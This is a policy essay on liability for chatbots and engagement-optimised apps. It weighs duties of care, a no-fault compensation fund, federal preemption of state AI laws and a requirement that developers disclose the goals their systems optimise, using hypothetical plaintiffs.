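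The Data Care Act, which senators first introduced in 2018, shows how drafting can narrow a duty of loyalty. The bill would have prohibited companies from using personal data to benefit themselves at a user's expense, but only where this either caused material physical or financial harm or was unexpected and highly offensive. Nora's depression might not meet either condition. Only officials could have enforced the duty, and Congress never passed the bill.

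The "duty of care" that senators debated in September 2026 is different. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Users could not sue over a breach of this duty to an official unless the statute also let them.

### A fund without proof of fault

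In 1986, Congress created a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Officials presume that the vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appears within a set time. New Zealand's much broader no-fault accident scheme generally covers mental injury only after a physical injury, a sexual offence or a traumatic event at work, so it keeps a version of the old limits on claims for distress.

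If an app's goal raises the number of depressed users from 100,000 to 105,000, and each illness costs 20,000 dollars, the 5,000 extra cases amount to 100 million dollars of harm. A fund that presumed causation would pay all 105,000 people, at a total cost of 2.1 billion dollars.

The fund could instead charge the developer 100 million dollars and divide the money equally, giving each person about 952 dollars. The developer would then pay for exactly the harm it had caused, which courts can't achieve when they require each plaintiff to show a probability of causation above 50 percent. But the 5,000 people whom the app made ill would receive less than a twentieth of their losses, and most of the money would go to others. Measuring the increase would also require a large experiment.

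How the fund raises money matters more for the goal than how it pays victims. A flat charge per user would be the same for a harmful app as for a harmless one. A charge per hour of use would discourage long sessions but would also penalise a language-tutoring app. Only a charge based on measured harm gives the developer the right incentive. A fund like this would be least useful now, because researchers do not yet have a trusted measure of that harm.

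### Should AI have its own liability rules?

Defenders of general law can point out that courts have already adapted. *Hedgepeth* extended the duty to avoid causing distress without a new statute, and the K.G.M. jury compensated depression under ordinary negligence law. Statutes, by contrast, can go out of date quickly. SB 243 required a reminder every three hours, and legislators had to replace that requirement within 11 months. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns for the AI LEAD Act, answers that a broad duty of reasonable care won't date so quickly. That is true, but negligence law already contains such a duty, so the argument supports the bill's drafting more than the need for a bill.

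General rules also avoid arguments about what counts as AI. A mobile game with hand-written rules can keep a lonely man spending as effectively as a language model can, and he deserves the same protection from both. Legislators can define AI broadly enough to include the game, as the AI LEAD Act does, but they are then writing a law for all software and should consider its effects on all of it.

Dean Ball's scepticism about tort law applies to both approaches. He worries that judges and juries set the standard of care case by case, after the event, so a developer cannot know in advance what the law requires. A federal claim for lack of "reasonable care" would preserve that uncertainty and give more people a reason to test it in court. The one-hour limit in Adam's Law is much clearer, but a company can more easily comply with a clear limit without changing its goal.

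New duties can also protect large companies from competition. In the California Assembly's analysis of *AB 2023*, a sister bill to Adam's Law, the American Innovators Network objects to disproportionate costs for start-ups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute says the bill does too little for children. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. This suggests that a market leader can afford to comply, though its support doesn't make the law bad. Legislators exempted operators with revenue below $500 million from the audits until 2032. The exemption helps competition, but it removes a safeguard for the companies least able to pay damages.

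The case for a new regime rests on the combined effect of gaps in existing law. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that consumers have "no clear path to accountability" while companies rush products to market. Nora has to win several arguments in one case, and a user with the same illness in another state may lose any of them. Relief can also come late, as it did for Kaley.

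A statute could settle the legal questions for everyone at once. It might not bring faster relief, since lawyers would spend years disputing phrases like "distortion of a person's behavior" and whether the First Amendment allows liability for it. Most of these designs would also do little for plaintiffs with weak evidence. The argument for new legislation is therefore strongest for Victor, whose loss is easy to measure but who has no suitable claim, and weaker for Nora, who has several possible claims but too little evidence.

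### Will Congress override the states?

California's laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

A House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, revived the idea (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In September, Senate negotiators discussed combining preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether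 the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

In October, Trahan also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Paul is a third party, so the proposal could matter to him if its definition of harm includes damage to reputation. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these measures by early December 2026.

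The risk of federal preemption gives plaintiffs a practical reason to value general law. A federal override of state "AI laws" would most obviously threaten SB 243, AB 316 and Adam's Law. Nora's negligence claim doesn't depend on an AI statute, so it would probably survive unless Congress displaced tort law too. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

Companies can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. California's AB 1709 requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Meta, TikTok and Google have asked a federal court to block the law before it takes effect in January, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged Governor Newsom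 to veto the bill because it thought the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would ban under-16s from social media altogether. A law that only requires companies to pay for proven harm restricts less speech in advance, although damages can still violate the First Amendment.

### Disclosing the goal

A more modest option would leave liability largely unchanged and require developers to record what they optimise. The company behind Nora's app would have to tell a regulator which signals it rewards and how heavily, and log each change. It would also have to keep a holdout group and survey those users' sleep and mood. Plaintiffs could obtain the records under a confidentiality order, and a court could presume a defect if the company had failed to keep them. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed a similar presumption when a developer refused to disclose evidence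 about a high-risk system.

This would address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages research into harm, because no developer could choose to stay ignorant. Courts would also have better evidence for deciding ordinary negligence claims, and legislators would not have to guess which features will matter in five years. The evidence might help developers too, since a good experiment could show that an app had not made its users ill.

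Adam's Law contains parts of this model. It combines risk assessments and audits with a right to sue, and its assessments must cover the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation". But it does not expressly require them to cover what the developer trains the chatbot to maximise. The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, and reports to the attorney general are confidential, so a family that sues will still depend on discovery.

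A disclosure law would have to require the formula a system optimises and the data behind it. Otherwise, a developer might report that it optimises "long-term satisfaction" and leave out that it estimates satisfaction from return visits. Companies would object that publishing the formula reveals trade secrets and helps spammers, which is a good reason to give it only to regulators and courts. They might also challenge the duty as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A list of training weights expresses much less opinion than those reports do, so a court might treat it more like a factory's emissions report.

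Smaller developers could not run a holdout large enough to detect a modest rise in depression. A regulator could pool their results or let them adopt a goal already tested in a larger trial. Without health measurements, Nora's lawyers would learn from disclosure only that the company had rewarded longer sessions, which they could probably have guessed.
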